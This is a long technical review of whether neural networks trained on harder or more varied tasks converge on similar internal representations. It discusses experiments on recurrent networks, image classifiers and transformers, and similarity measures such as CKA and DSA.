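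Theiss and colleagues argue that contravariance need not hold for networks with spare capacity unless something besides the task constrains them. In their view, models in practice arguably grow along with the complexity of their tasks, so the range of possible implementations need not narrow. In support, they prove that the range of similarity scores a single function allows grows with the number of units until it reaches a limit.

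The objection is mainly a problem for the multitask scaling hypothesis, since Cao and Yamins already recommend networks with little spare capacity. Defenders of the hypothesis can point out that the number of free directions doesn't measure how different trained networks are, because weights can vary more between networks as tasks get harder without representations doing the same. And if spare capacity were the deciding factor in how similar models are, larger models should be less alike, but alignment rises with scale among models that take the same kind of input.

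That is a good reason to doubt that spare capacity prevents convergence. But it also suggests that something other than the tasks leads large networks to similar solutions. The simplicity bias that Huh and colleagues describe is one candidate.

### Which solutions training reaches

Task difficulty alone can't predict how similar trained networks will be, because training reaches some solutions more often than others. Networks would be alike even on an easy task with countless solutions if nearly every run ended in the same small region of the solution space, and they could disagree even when few solutions remained if different runs or training methods favoured different regions.

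*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's position and returns its colour, so its entire behaviour is a single image, and the activity of each unit can also be shown as an image. The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose pictures they liked and an evolutionary algorithm bred new ones from the networks that drew them. The second had the same architecture but started from random weights and learned to copy the skull by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights in small steps to reduce error.

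The two skulls look identical, but the networks' internal activity is very different. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in early layers, and different units correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. Changing one weight can open the mouth or make the skull wink. In the trained network, the activity is patchy and shows no clear symmetry until the output, and changing any weight distorts the picture. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organization a "fractured entangled representation" because it handles one regularity in several disconnected places and mixes features that should vary separately. They also looked at the activity along other axes, in case a rotation had hidden the order, and still found disorder.

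So two networks with the same architecture and practically the same output can have very different representations, depending on how the search found them. Kumar and colleagues suspect that aiming at a single fixed objective contributes more to this than gradient descent does. They cite earlier experiments in which evolution towards a fixed target image also produced needlessly complicated networks.

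The pictures are weaker evidence against convergence than they appear, though. Drawing one image is a narrow task with many solutions. The main comparison is also between an evolved network and a trained one, so it doesn't show that two trained networks would differ from each other; they might be disordered in the same way.

Kumar and colleagues ask whether a network that had to draw many skulls would eventually represent symmetry once and reuse it, as the multitask hypothesis suggests, but they leave the question open. In their example from language models, GPT-3, released in 2020, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials, but failed all three times with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake, but correct answers alone can't show whether it learned one general method of adding or enough separate methods to cover both cases.

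Later experiments on the same kind of network found that extra constraints can make trained representations more orderly. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained a network to draw a butterfly while a second network tried to compress the first one's internal activity. Rewarding the first network for activity that was easy to compress made its representations more regular and left the picture almost unchanged.

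*Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (Do, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes removing units that nearly duplicated others and retraining the rest. This cut one network from 5,477 weights to 343 and made its internal patterns more symmetrical. To measure order, the researchers slightly changed individual weights and checked whether the picture was still recognisable. Three standard pruning methods that left the same number of weights scored zero on this test, so small size wasn't enough by itself to produce order.

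Two networks can represent the same data differently even if both representations are orderly. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, give the example of a V-shaped curve, $y=|x|$, with data only between −1 and 1. One network might represent it as a single fold and another as part of a repeating zigzag. Both representations are orderly and fit the data perfectly. Data from outside the interval would rule one of them out, and Huh and colleagues expect more data to narrow the possibilities in this way. But Lehman and Stanley think that several equally plausible orderly solutions nearly always fit the same data.

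### What the inference needs

A task hard enough to leave one group of similar functions, rather than two like the XOR families, is only the starting point. To get from there to similar representations, the argument needs three additions:

1. The networks should be minimal, with no redundant units. Yamins and Nayebi prove that for minimal networks on a sufficiently hard task, affine equivalence in neighbouring layers forces single units to match as well.
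2. Some form of regularisation or noise should select among the solutions that remain, and it should be the same for both learners. A preference for small weights can make up for spare capacity in Theiss and colleagues' setting, where the selected kernel stays the same as the network gets wider. But Braun and colleagues found that minimising the weights and minimising the strength of the representation generally lead to different kernels, even for the same function.
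3. The prediction should name a measure of similarity in advance, because two networks can match perfectly by one measure and poorly by another.

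## Experiments that make the task harder

One way to test the contravariance principle directly is to train many networks on easier and harder versions of one task and measure how much the networks differ at each level of difficulty. Huang, Singh and colleagues (2025) did this in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*. Recurrent networks feed their activity at one moment back into themselves at the next, which lets them retain information over time. The researchers trained 3,400 networks, 50 in each of 68 conditions, and concluded that the findings "empirically validate the Contravariance Principle". Only 15 of the conditions varied task difficulty. The others varied network size, how strongly training reshaped the network, and penalties on its connections.

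### The flip-flop task and three ways to make it harder

In the flip-flop task, a network receives N input channels. Each channel is usually 0 but sometimes carries a pulse of +1 or −1. The network must keep outputting the sign of the last pulse on every channel. If the latest pulses on three channels were +1, −1 and −1, the correct output is (+1, −1, −1) until another pulse arrives.

There are $2^N$ such combinations, so a network must distinguish two memories when there is one channel, eight when there are three and 16 when there are four. Trained networks usually give each combination its own stable state, a pattern of activity that sustains itself without input. With three channels, the eight stable states lie roughly at the corners of a cube.

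Huang and colleagues used three other tasks. In delayed discrimination, the network receives two pulses separated by a delay and reports which was stronger. In sine-wave generation, it produces a wave of a requested frequency. In path integration, it tracks its position from its speed and direction.

They made all four tasks harder by adding channels or, for path integration, a third spatial dimension. They also lengthened the delay in delayed discrimination, the only task that needed a long memory (about 25 time steps by their estimate, compared with one or two for the others). Finally, they gave that task a second objective, so that it required reporting how much the two pulses differed as well as which was stronger.

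The networks in these comparisons all had 128 units. Huang and colleagues stopped training each network soon after its error fell below a threshold that was the same for every version of a task, so the networks performed about equally well when compared.

### Dynamics, weights and behaviour

Huang and colleagues compared the networks at three levels. The first was dynamics, meaning how a network's activity changes from one moment to the next. For each network they fitted a matrix $A$ that predicts the next state from recent ones. The distance between networks X and Y is the difference that remains between their matrices after the best rotation or reflection $C$:

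$$d(X,Y)=\min_{C}\lVert A_X-CA_YC^{-1}\rVert_F.$$

Dynamical Similarity Analysis (DSA) measures the distance between matrices that describe how each network's activity changes from one step to the next. If activity shrinks to 90% of its value at each step in one network and to 50% in another, the matrices are the numbers 0.9 and 0.5, and the distance is 0.4.

To compare connection weights, the researchers renumbered one network's units to match the other's as closely as possible and measured the remaining difference. To compare behaviour, they doubled the length of the trials, or of the delay in delayed discrimination, and calculated how widely the networks' errors varied. The behavioural measure is crude because it counts two networks as alike when they make different mistakes of the same size.

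| Change | Dynamics | Weights | Error on longer trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | more alike | less alike | more alike |
| Stronger reshaping by training | more alike | less alike | less alike |
| Larger network | more alike | more alike | more alike |
| Penalty that simplifies the connections | more alike | more alike | more alike |

The result in the first row held for added channels in all four tasks, and for the longer delay and the second objective in delayed discrimination. The second objective also produced extra lines of stable states in the networks' activity, so it affected how they stored information. Dynamics and weights followed the same pattern in a fifth task, predicting a chaotic system with 16, 24 or 32 variables, and in a more complex type of recurrent network on the sine-wave task.

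The networks never became identical, though. The average distance between the dynamics of two networks remained about ten times the distance between two samples of activity from a single network.

### Whether the results validate the principle

The harder tasks made the networks' dynamics more alike, as the principle predicts, but moved their weights further apart on Cao and Yamins's landscape of possible connection strengths. Huang and colleagues suggest that good solutions to harder tasks are more isolated from one another, and that training on such tasks moves networks further from their random starting points. Neither suggestion is a problem for someone who cares only about what a network computes.

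A bigger problem for theories of representational convergence is that harder tasks did not consistently make the networks' static representations more alike. Huang and colleagues report this in the appendix, where they measured similarity with singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA). SVCCA keeps the main directions in which each network's activity varies and finds the weighted sums that correlate best across the two networks, so it is similar in aim to a test of affine equivalence.

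Their explanation is that recurrent networks compute through changes over time, which SVCCA can't detect. Shuffling both networks' time steps in the same way would leave the SVCCA score unchanged but destroy the sequence that DSA depends on. Huang and colleagues expect SVCCA to be more useful for feedforward networks, in which activity passes from input to output without looping back.

They had good reason to focus on dynamics. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, had trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks, including the three-channel flip-flop. In SVCCA comparisons, these networks grouped by architecture and type of unit. Some trained networks even looked more like untrained networks of the same architecture than like trained networks of another. Yet nearly all the networks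 had the same arrangement of stable states and routes between them.

That history makes DSA a reasonable choice, but similar dynamics don't imply similar representations. The study found no consistent effect of difficulty on the representations themselves. So it supports a version of contravariance about how networks compute, but gives little support to the claim that hard tasks make networks represent inputs alike.

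To estimate how much of the DSA distance between networks was noise, Huang and colleagues split each network's activity into two samples and compared the two. These distances also shrank on harder tasks. For the flip-flop task, the 95% interval fell from 0.011–0.013 on the easiest version to 0.006–0.009 on the hardest, and for path integration it fell from 0.023–0.037 to 0.010–0.018. Perhaps the estimates simply became less noisy. But DSA scores depend on the method's settings and the number of dimensions, so part of the apparent convergence might come from the measure. Dividing the distance between networks by each network's distance from itself would help settle this.

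#### Feature learning

Huang and colleagues also measured more feature learning on the harder versions of all four tasks. Feature learning means that a network builds new patterns of activity during training. A large network with random connections already contains many patterns, so it can often learn an easy task by combining them and adjusting them only slightly. On a harder task, it has to build new ones.

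They then kept the task the same and varied feature learning by dividing the network's output by a number, $\gamma$. When $\gamma$ is large, the network's internal activity has to change more to produce the same output. Raising $\gamma$ made dynamics more alike and weights less alike, just as a harder task did.

The cause of the convergence is therefore unclear. Contravariance could work through feature learning, since solutions that reuse random patterns may be good enough for an easy task but fail on a hard one. Or a hard task may push training further towards a solution that training already favours, even though many other solutions would still work.

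Feature learning can't explain the behavioural results. It made errors on longer trials more varied, perhaps because the networks fitted the training trials too closely, whereas harder tasks made the errors less varied. But feature learning could still explain the results on dynamics. Testing this would require comparing easy and hard versions of a task in networks that had done the same amount of feature learning.

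#### More of the same task

Adding channels makes a task harder in Cao and Yamins's sense, since a network that handles three channels can also handle two if the third is left silent and its output ignored. But Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this effectively duplicates the task. A four-channel network doesn't have to combine different abilities. The longer delay and the second objective are less repetitive, but Huang and colleagues tried them only on delayed discrimination. None of these experiments tests the multitask scaling hypothesis, which concerns tasks that differ from one another.

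### Larger networks were more alike

Huang and colleagues found that larger networks were more alike in dynamics, weights and behaviour on all four tasks. They compared networks of 64, 128 and 256 units, scaling the weights and learning rates to keep feature learning roughly constant. On the three-channel flip-flop, they also tried 12 sizes between 32 and 512 units and found the same trend in dynamics and weights. Cao and Yamins's advice to use networks just large enough for the task suggests the opposite, that larger networks should differ more.

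The control for feature learning mattered most on the flip-flop task. With ordinary scaling, the widest flip-flop networks did much less feature learning and had less similar dynamics than the smaller ones. On the other tasks, larger networks were more alike with either kind of scaling.

Huang and Rajan (2026), in a summary of the paper, advise researchers who want to find shared mechanisms to use larger networks, stronger penalties on the connections, or harder tasks. The first suggestion contradicts Cao and Yamins's advice, but the experiment doesn't really test that advice. A single unit that excites itself strongly enough has two stable values, one positive and one negative, and a strong pulse can switch it between them, so three units are enough in principle for the three-channel flip-flop. Since the smallest networks had 32 units, the experiment compared networks with a lot of spare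 capacity to networks with even more.

The penalties fit Cao and Yamins's reasoning better. One pushed many connections to zero, and the other reduced the number of independent patterns in the connections. Both limit what a network can do with its spare units, and they made networks more alike at all three levels.

That doesn't explain why networks with more possible solutions should end up more similar. In a follow-up led by the same first author, *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026) measured the space around individual solutions. They trained image classifiers of different widths to sort photographs into different numbers of categories. For each network, they estimated the share of directions in which its weights could change slightly without much effect on the output.

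This share fell with more categories, as contravariance predicts, and rose with wider networks. But even the narrowest network on the hardest task kept a large share of such directions.

Huang, Ostrow and colleagues conclude that larger networks have more solutions, at least near the one that training finds, but that training reaches a narrower range of them. This would reconcile Cao and Yamins's point about spare capacity with the greater similarity of large networks. It also means that similarity among trained networks does not reliably indicate how many solutions a task allows.

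### Solutions that training rarely finds

Before these experiments, researchers had disagreed about how much the solutions to a task vary. Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021), in *Charting and Navigating the Space of Solutions for Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained 400 networks of 20 to 50 units on each of three tasks. In one of these, delayed discrimination, some networks stored the first pulse by settling into a nearly constant state, while others settled into a cycle. Both methods worked on the training trials, but with stronger pulses and longer delays the output of a cycling network could start to oscillate.

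Turner and colleagues thought that a more complex task could make networks more similar, because it places more constraints on them, or less similar, because it may allow more algorithms. They described their results as "superficially opposite" to those of Maheswaranathan and colleagues, and suspected that the difference came from the choice of tasks and their use of unfamiliar inputs. The later experiments on difficulty suggest that the added constraints matter more, at least for delayed discrimination.

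Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*, searched for solutions that ordinary training misses. They first trained 40 networks to add up one of two noisy signals, with a cue showing which one to use. All 40 found essentially the same solution despite different random starts. They then trained new networks with a penalty that grew when a network's activity could linearly predict an earlier network's. These new networks solved the same task with oscillating activity.

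The same method produced flip-flop networks that remember without using stable states. The task therefore doesn't require the $2^N$ stable states, although training tends to produce solutions that have them. Some of the alternative solutions also performed better than the standard ones in difficult or unfamiliar conditions, so they aren't just broken versions of them.

Huang, Ostrow and colleagues found alternatives without training new networks from scratch. They start with a trained network, change its weights in a direction that hardly affects the output, and then make small corrections to restore the original output. They can move far from the starting network by repeating these two steps.

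When they did this to three-channel flip-flop networks with 64 units, the eight stable states disappeared. The activity kept drifting but stayed within eight separate regions, so the output remained correct. They also steered some of these searches towards activity as different as possible from the original. The resulting networks differed from the original far more than independently trained networks did, yet all of them solved the task with over 99.9% accuracy.

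#### Why training favours some solutions

A simpler memory task shows how a preference for small weights can pick out one solution among very many. Qian and Pehlevan (2026), in *Efficiency and Robustness Partition the Solution Space for Memory in Recurrent Networks*, studied linear networks that receive a number and have to repeat it after a delay $\tau$. If $b$ holds the input weights, $W$ the recurrent weights and $c$ the output weights, a network solves the task whenever

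$$c^{\top}e^{(W-I)\tau}b=1.$$

A network with 100 units has 10,200 weights, which have to satisfy only this one equation. Gradient descent starting from small weights finds a solution that holds the number in a single, slowly fading pattern of activity. This solution is close to the one with the smallest weights.

The solutions that use the least activity are very different. They pass the number along a chain of patterns and amplify it just before the network has to answer. These networks need large weights and are more sensitive to noise. In the linear feedforward networks that Braun and colleagues studied, noise in the connections selected one kernel. In recurrent networks, Qian and Pehlevan found that resistance to noise generally conflicts with low activity, so different pressures can select different solutions to the same task.

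Even without such interventions, networks trained on the same task may share only part of their solution. In *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks*, Yamaguti and Nakamura (2026) trained 20 networks to switch between four rhythms. In every network a distinct group of units produced the slowest rhythm, but the overlap between the groups for the other three varied from network to network. They didn't test different levels of difficulty, so the study can't show whether a harder task would have removed this variation.

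### Feedforward and vision networks

Feedforward networks would give a cleaner test of representational convergence because their activity doesn't unfold over time, so a static comparison would not miss any dynamics. The experiment on image classifiers comes closest to this test because it varied the number of categories, but it measured how much room each solution had to vary rather than whether separately trained networks became more alike.

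The same researchers also applied their search to a vision model with 22 million parameters, already trained on ImageNet, which is Cao and Yamins's main example of a demanding task. The aim was to make the altered model's representations less similar to the original's while keeping its outputs nearly the same on 512 photographs of places.

The search changed the weights by only 1.3%, and accuracy on ImageNet fell by less than 1%. By CKA, however, the altered model was less similar to the original than any of seven other trained models, which varied in architecture, objective and training data. Even a model with random weights was more similar to the original than the altered model was. The nearest-neighbour score also fell substantially, although the search wasn't designed to lower it.

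This is strong evidence that classifying ImageNet doesn't determine a large network's representations, at least by these two measures. It doesn't show that ordinary training produces such varied networks. Huang, Ostrow and colleagues suggest that models look alike partly because training reaches only a small part of what the task allows. Like other objections based on spare capacity, this is a bigger problem for Huh and colleagues than for Cao and Yamins.

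Ordinary training can also produce different representations when the final layer is small. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) describes networks that sort images into ten categories and have only two units in that layer. Two of these networks performed about equally well, but one placed trucks between cars and ships, and the other between cars and horses. With only two units, which categories end up next to each other may depend on chance early in training. In a separate experiment on artificial data, wider networks had more similar representations. Kornblith and colleagues had found the same for image classifiers in 2019, and similarity levelled off at smaller widths in the early layers than in the later ones.

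Contrary to the expected effect of difficulty, *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) reports that feedforward networks are less similar to each other on nonlinear tasks such as XOR than on simpler ones. It attributes this to XOR having several solutions with dissimilar kernels, which Theiss and colleagues also found.

XOR is harder than a linear task in the everyday sense, since no weighted sum of the two inputs can solve it. The comparison counts against the looser idea that harder computations make networks more alike. It doesn't contradict Cao and Yamins's definition, because a network that solves XOR doesn't necessarily solve the linear task.

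## Experiments that add more tasks about the same world

The experiments on difficulty mostly gave networks more of the same task. Giving them different tasks about the same inputs might matter more, because even a very hard task can depend on only a small part of the information in the inputs.

### Why variety might matter more than difficulty

Suppose again that objects differ in size, brightness, speed and temperature, and that these four factors vary independently and by equal amounts. Each task is to report one weighted sum of the factors. One network reports size plus speed, and another reports size minus temperature. Both are linear and minimal, so each keeps only one number per object. Linear CKA between them is the squared correlation between their numbers. The two sums share one of their two terms, so the correlation is 0.5 and CKA is 0.25.

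Requiring answers to be ten times as precise makes both tasks harder in Cao and Yamins's sense, but each network keeps the same number as before, and CKA stays at 0.25.

Extra tasks do change the score. A minimal network with $k$ independent tasks keeps $k$ directions in the space of factors. If it represents them all equally strongly, and the columns of $U_A$ and $U_B$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span each network's directions, then

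$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{1}{k}\lVert U_B^{\top}U_A\rVert_F^2.$$

With random weights and $d$ factors, a share $k/d$ of each direction's squared length falls, on average, within the other network's $k$ directions. Summing over $k$ directions and dividing by $k$ gives an expected CKA of $k/d$. So two networks that have no task in common still become more alike as each takes on more tasks:

| Tasks per network (four factors) | Average CKA, random tasks | Lowest possible CKA |
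|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 |

The last column matters because real tasks aren't random. If one network's two tasks involve only size and brightness, and the other's involve only speed and temperature, the networks have nothing in common. With three tasks each, some overlap is unavoidable, because two separate sets of three directions would need six dimensions and there are only four.

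This is only an illustration, and it leaves out spare capacity and differences in how strongly networks represent each factor. The result also depends heavily on the number of factors. In a world with 1,000 factors, ten random tasks per network would give an average CKA of 0.01.

A theorem presented in 2024 at ICML, a machine-learning conference, gives a similar result for nonlinear networks. It covers yes-or-no tasks whose answers depend on only a few directions in a much larger input. Training one network on many such tasks with a simple method provably recovers all of these directions. There is usually no such guarantee for training on a single randomly drawn task.

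### Seven puzzles about one map

The most direct test of the multitask hypothesis so far uses a world that is simple enough to control completely. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, took the positions of 5,075 real cities on a flat map and gave each city a random number as its name. Seven tasks ask about these positions:

- the distance between two cities
- the area of the triangle formed by three cities
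- the angle formed by three cities
- the compass direction from one city to another
- whether a city lies inside the shape formed by several others
- the perimeter of such a shape
- whether the line between two cities crosses the line between two others

Park wrote each question and answer as a line of text, such as "dist(c_0865,c_4879)=769", and trained small transformers (the type of network behind current language models) to predict the lines one character at a time. The models never received any coordinates. To compare the models, Park recorded how each one represented every city, usually in the fifth of its six layers, and computed linear CKA between the models' representations.

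Models trained on a single task arranged the cities very differently. The distance task produced long threads, the angle task a curved sheet, and the compass task separate clusters. CKA between models trained on different tasks fell as low as 0.48, and even models trained on the same task could differ considerably if they started from different random weights.

Models trained on two tasks were much more alike, even when they had no task in common. CKA was above 0.84 for every pair of task combinations in the main comparison. Among models that shared no tasks, average CKA in the later layers was about 0.85 with two tasks and no higher with three. Random starting weights also mattered less, and two models trained on the same pair of tasks from different starting weights scored at least 0.89.

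#### Accuracy, training time and variety of examples

Better performance can't easily explain the convergence, because the single-task models also reached high accuracy on every task except line crossing. The amount of training can't explain it either, because every model went through 42 million lines, whatever the number of tasks.

The number of different lines varied, however, because Park generated one million per task. A single-task model saw the same million lines 42 times, while a two-task model saw two million lines 21 times. More varied examples of one task might have produced some of the same convergence. Training single-task models on two or three million different lines would test this.

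The line-crossing task also shows that extra tasks can affect which solutions training finds, as well as which ones are possible. No model learned the task when trained on it alone, but models learned it when Park paired it with any other task. Adding a task can't create new solutions to the crossing task, so the second task must have helped training find an existing one. Park suggests that the easier task gives the model a map of the cities, which it can then use to work out whether lines cross.

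#### What the second task changed

The four-factor example doesn't explain these results very well. In that example, networks differ because each lacks information that the other has. But Park could recover city coordinates from nearly all the single-task models with a weighted sum of their units, so those models already had the information.

*Multi-Task Pretraining Drives Representational Convergence*, another account of the experiment, reports that all the models contain a linear map of the world, but multi-task training strengthens it until it dominates the representation. CKA rises because it mainly reflects the strongest directions. A looser measure, such as how well one can read the coordinates from the representation, would have shown much of the agreement before the second task was added.

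A second task may help determine the map's proportions. Doubling a map's width and halving its height leaves the area of every triangle unchanged, so a model that has learned only about areas could use a badly stretched map. If the cities were equally spread out in both directions, CKA between the stretched map and the original would be 0.75. Adding the angle task would rule out the stretched map.

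How tightly a task constrains the map can't fully explain convergence, though. Distances alone determine everything about a map except its position, its rotation and whether it is a mirror image, and CKA ignores all three. The distance models should therefore have been among the most similar, but they were the least similar to the rest. Park leaves open why training on several tasks makes the map more prominent.

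#### How far the result reaches

All the models share one architecture, and the main comparisons use three random starts. A larger comparison of 105 pairs of two-task models with no task in common used only one start. Park didn't calibrate the scores against chance, as Gröger and colleagues recommend, but this is probably a minor problem here because the chance level seems to be low. Models that failed to learn the crossing task had a CKA near zero with the others.

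The two-dimensional world is a bigger limitation. All seven puzzles depend on the same two coordinates, although the public summary of *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* describes convergence even between puzzles "that have nothing in common". The experiment shows that models can converge without sharing a task if their tasks draw on the same facts.

### Tasks that need different facts

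Researchers can also train networks on the same inputs but give them tasks that depend on different parts of those inputs. In *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) made images that each combine a shape, a digit and a colour. They trained pairs of image classifiers with the same architecture on the same images, and changed only the labels.

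In the simplest case, one network learned to name the shape and the other learned to name the digit. In the next, each network learned two attributes, one of which they shared. Finally, both learned all three. The table gives the CKA on a straight line that Li and colleagues fitted to their results:

| Attributes each network learned | Attributes shared | Fitted CKA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.01 |
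| 2 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.65 |

The first row is close to the extreme case in the four-factor example, where tasks depend on separate factors and the networks have nothing in common. It also shows that training on identical inputs isn't enough to make representations alike. If the shape and digit networks had learned the full structure of the images regardless of their labels, they should have had much more in common.

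Li and colleagues present the experiment as evidence that shared tasks drive convergence, and it is good evidence for that. It doesn't test whether the number of tasks matters, because networks trained on more attributes also share more of them. The difficulty increases too, from sorting images into 8 or 10 categories with one attribute to 800 with all three. With a fourth attribute, two networks could each learn two attributes without sharing any. If those networks were more alike than networks trained on one attribute each, that would support the multitask hypothesis.

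The same researchers also kept the task fixed and varied how many training images two networks shared. On a standard collection of photographs in 100 categories, the fitted CKA rose from 0.45 with no shared images to 0.57 with all of them shared. Networks trained on the same task were therefore fairly similar even when they were trained on different photographs.

Across Li and colleagues' experiments, similarity was more closely related to task overlap than to data overlap. This comparison is rough because the two kinds of experiment used different images and partly different types of network. The networks were also small, and the researchers caution against applying the results to today's large models.

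### How many tasks are enough

In *Disentangling Representations through Multi-Task Learning*, Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024) prove that, for one kind of world, a network with enough tasks must represent every underlying factor. The state of this world is a hidden point $x^*$ with $D$ coordinates. The network receives a series of noisy measurements of the point, scrambled by a fixed function that loses no information, and must answer $N$ yes-or-no questions about the point at the same time.

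Each question is which side of a straight boundary the point lies on. For example, the two coordinates might be the amounts of food and water in a place, and the question might be whether the place is worth visiting. A hungry animal would give more weight to food and a thirsty one to water, so their boundaries would be at different angles.

#### From probabilities to positions

The proof concerns an ideal network, which always gives the correct probability of "yes". Let $c_i$ be a unit vector perpendicular to boundary $i$, let $b_i$ be the boundary's offset, and let $\sigma$ be the size of the noise. After $t$ measurements the correct probability is

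$$\hat{Y}_i=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{t}}{\sigma}\,(c_i^{\top}\mu-b_i)\right),$$

where $\mu$ is the best estimate of the hidden point and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a distance into a probability. If the noise is 0.2 and there have been four measurements, a probability of 84% means that the estimate lies 0.1 beyond the boundary. A probability of 98% means that it lies about 0.2 beyond.

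So every correct probability reveals a distance. Distances from enough boundaries determine the position of the estimate, much as a phone can work out where it is from its distances to several masts. The theorem needs three conditions:

- there are at least as many tasks as factors, $N\ge D$
- the boundaries face in enough different directions to cover all the factors
- the measurements contain some noise

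Under these conditions, the network's internal state must encode $\mu$. With the usual output functions, a weighted sum of the network's units plus a constant approximately recovers it. If there are many more tasks than factors and the boundaries are random, the directions that encode different factors also become perpendicular. Vafidis and colleagues call such a representation disentangled.

The noise condition matters because, without noise, a perfect network would assign every answer a probability of 0 or 1, which shows only which side of the boundary a point is on. Noise makes the correct probabilities less extreme near the boundary, so the network has to represent each point's distance from it.

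#### Testing the theorem

Vafidis and colleagues trained several types of recurrent network, as well as transformers based on GPT-2. Using points from three quarters of the plane, they fitted a weighted sum of each network's units to recover the hidden point, then tested it on the remaining quarter. In recurrent networks with two factors, this sum explained a median of 96% of the variation there, compared with 97% when they fitted it using points from the whole plane.

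When there were fewer tasks than factors, the recovered positions were poor. They improved when the number of tasks reached the number of factors, almost immediately in transformers but more gradually in recurrent networks with many factors. More noise could partly make up for fewer tasks, as recurrent networks trained on three tasks with more noise did about as well on the unseen quarter as those trained on 12 tasks with less noise.

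Jeffrey Johnston and Stefano Fusi reported in 2023 that feedforward networks without noise develop representations of this kind when trained on several tasks. Vafidis and colleagues extended this work by adding the proof, an analysis of the role of noise, and networks that gather evidence over time.

#### What the theorem implies for convergence

If two ideal networks answer entirely different sets of questions, and each set covers all the factors, both networks must contain a linear copy of the same estimate. This is the best available theoretical support for the claim that learners with different tasks can converge. Each network needs at least as many tasks as there are factors, and CKA reaches 1 at that same threshold in the four-factor example.

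But networks that contain the same map can still have different representations, as Braun and colleagues found in linear networks. The experiments compared each network with the true position of the point, not with other networks, so they don't show how similar the networks were overall. Single units in these networks responded to mixtures of factors, so there is no reason to expect axis alignment.

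Vafidis and colleagues attribute convergence mainly to how varied and comprehensive the tasks are, whereas Huh and colleagues attribute it to a shared statistical model of reality. If Vafidis and colleagues are right, learners should converge when their tasks together cover the underlying factors, and richer tasks should lead to a more detailed model of the world.

The two accounts make the same prediction for learners whose tasks cover everything, but different predictions for learners that see a rich world and need only part of it. The results from the shape and digit networks favour the account that emphasises tasks, at least for classifiers. Defenders of Huh and colleagues could fairly reply that the hypothesis isn't about tasks as narrow as naming a shape.

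### What large models show

The comparison of 78 vision models can't isolate the effect of the number of tasks, because skill, size and training data varied along with it. Testing this properly would require training large models on different numbers of tasks while keeping everything else the same. That is expensive, so researchers have instead compared existing models and tried to separate the effects of objective, data and architecture.

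#### Objective, data and architecture

Ciernik, Linhardt and colleagues (2024), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, compared 64 vision models on 23 sets of images. On each set, they computed CKA for every pair of models. They checked whether pairs that were relatively similar on one set, such as photographs of flowers, were also relatively similar on another, such as microscope images of tissue. The correlation between two sets averaged 0.76.

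The pattern's consistency depended mainly on the models' training objective, and much less on their architecture or size. The pattern was most consistent for self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels, and least consistent for models trained on labelled categories. A more consistent pattern doesn't necessarily mean more similar representations. Models trained to match images with captions had the most similar representations, whatever their architecture.

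Captions describe many aspects of a picture, so the multitask hypothesis could explain why caption-trained models have similar representations. But only caption-trained models used the very largest datasets, and only models trained on labels used one large labelled collection. Ciernik and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it hard to separate the effect of the training objective from that of the data.

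Ciernik and colleagues' results on accuracy are a more direct problem for the idea that demanding tasks allow only one kind of solution. On ImageNet, many pairs of models were both accurate and dissimilar. On narrower sets of one kind of thing, such as flowers, they found no such pairs. They suggest that varied photographs contain many contextual clues, which allow several successful strategies, whereas telling similar flowers apart requires particular details. If so, a broad range of inputs can allow more kinds of solution than a narrow one. However, the models were general-purpose and hadn't been trained specifically on the narrow sets.

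Studies that compare how objective and architecture affect similarity between models have reached opposite conclusions. *MOSAIC* (2026) examined models of microscope images used in pathology. Models with the same objective were more alike by all seven measures in all six groups of comparisons, while a shared architecture had no consistent effect. The only pair with identical architectures was unusually dissimilar by measures sensitive to geometry.

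*The Triangle of Similarity* (2026), by contrast, identifies architecture as the main predictor of similarity. Transformers formed one group and convolutional networks another, even though the transformers included models trained on labels, on images alone and on images with text. The choice of similarity measure may explain part of the disagreement. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) reports that the training procedure and the objective affect different criteria of alignment. But both conflicting studies used CKA, so the choice of models probably matters as well.

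A more balanced collection of models would help. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) describes 35 vision models that differ in architecture and objective but share the same training data. Its purpose is to evaluate similarity measures, though, and it doesn't vary the number of training tasks.

#### Does predicting text count as many tasks?

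Huh and colleagues count next-word prediction as a large number of tasks, so by their reasoning it should be especially good at producing convergence. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) compares next-word prediction with joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which learn to predict the representation of one view of something from another view of the same thing.

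When the paired views reflected the same state of the world, a JEPA needed 21.6 million training samples to reach a level of alignment that took next-token prediction 900 million. Both used the same training corpus, so the objective alone made a large difference. It is hard to see how counting tasks would have predicted which objective would need fewer samples. The accompanying theorem, like the proof by Huh and colleagues about events that occur together, depends on how the data are paired, not on the number of tasks.

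*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* reports that vision and language models trained separately can be better aligned than models trained explicitly to connect images and text.

#### Comparisons with the brain

Another approach is to ask whether language models become more like the human brain when they learn more tasks. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 brain-scan studies, most of which measured how well a weighted sum of a model's units predicted brain activity while people read, listened or watched.

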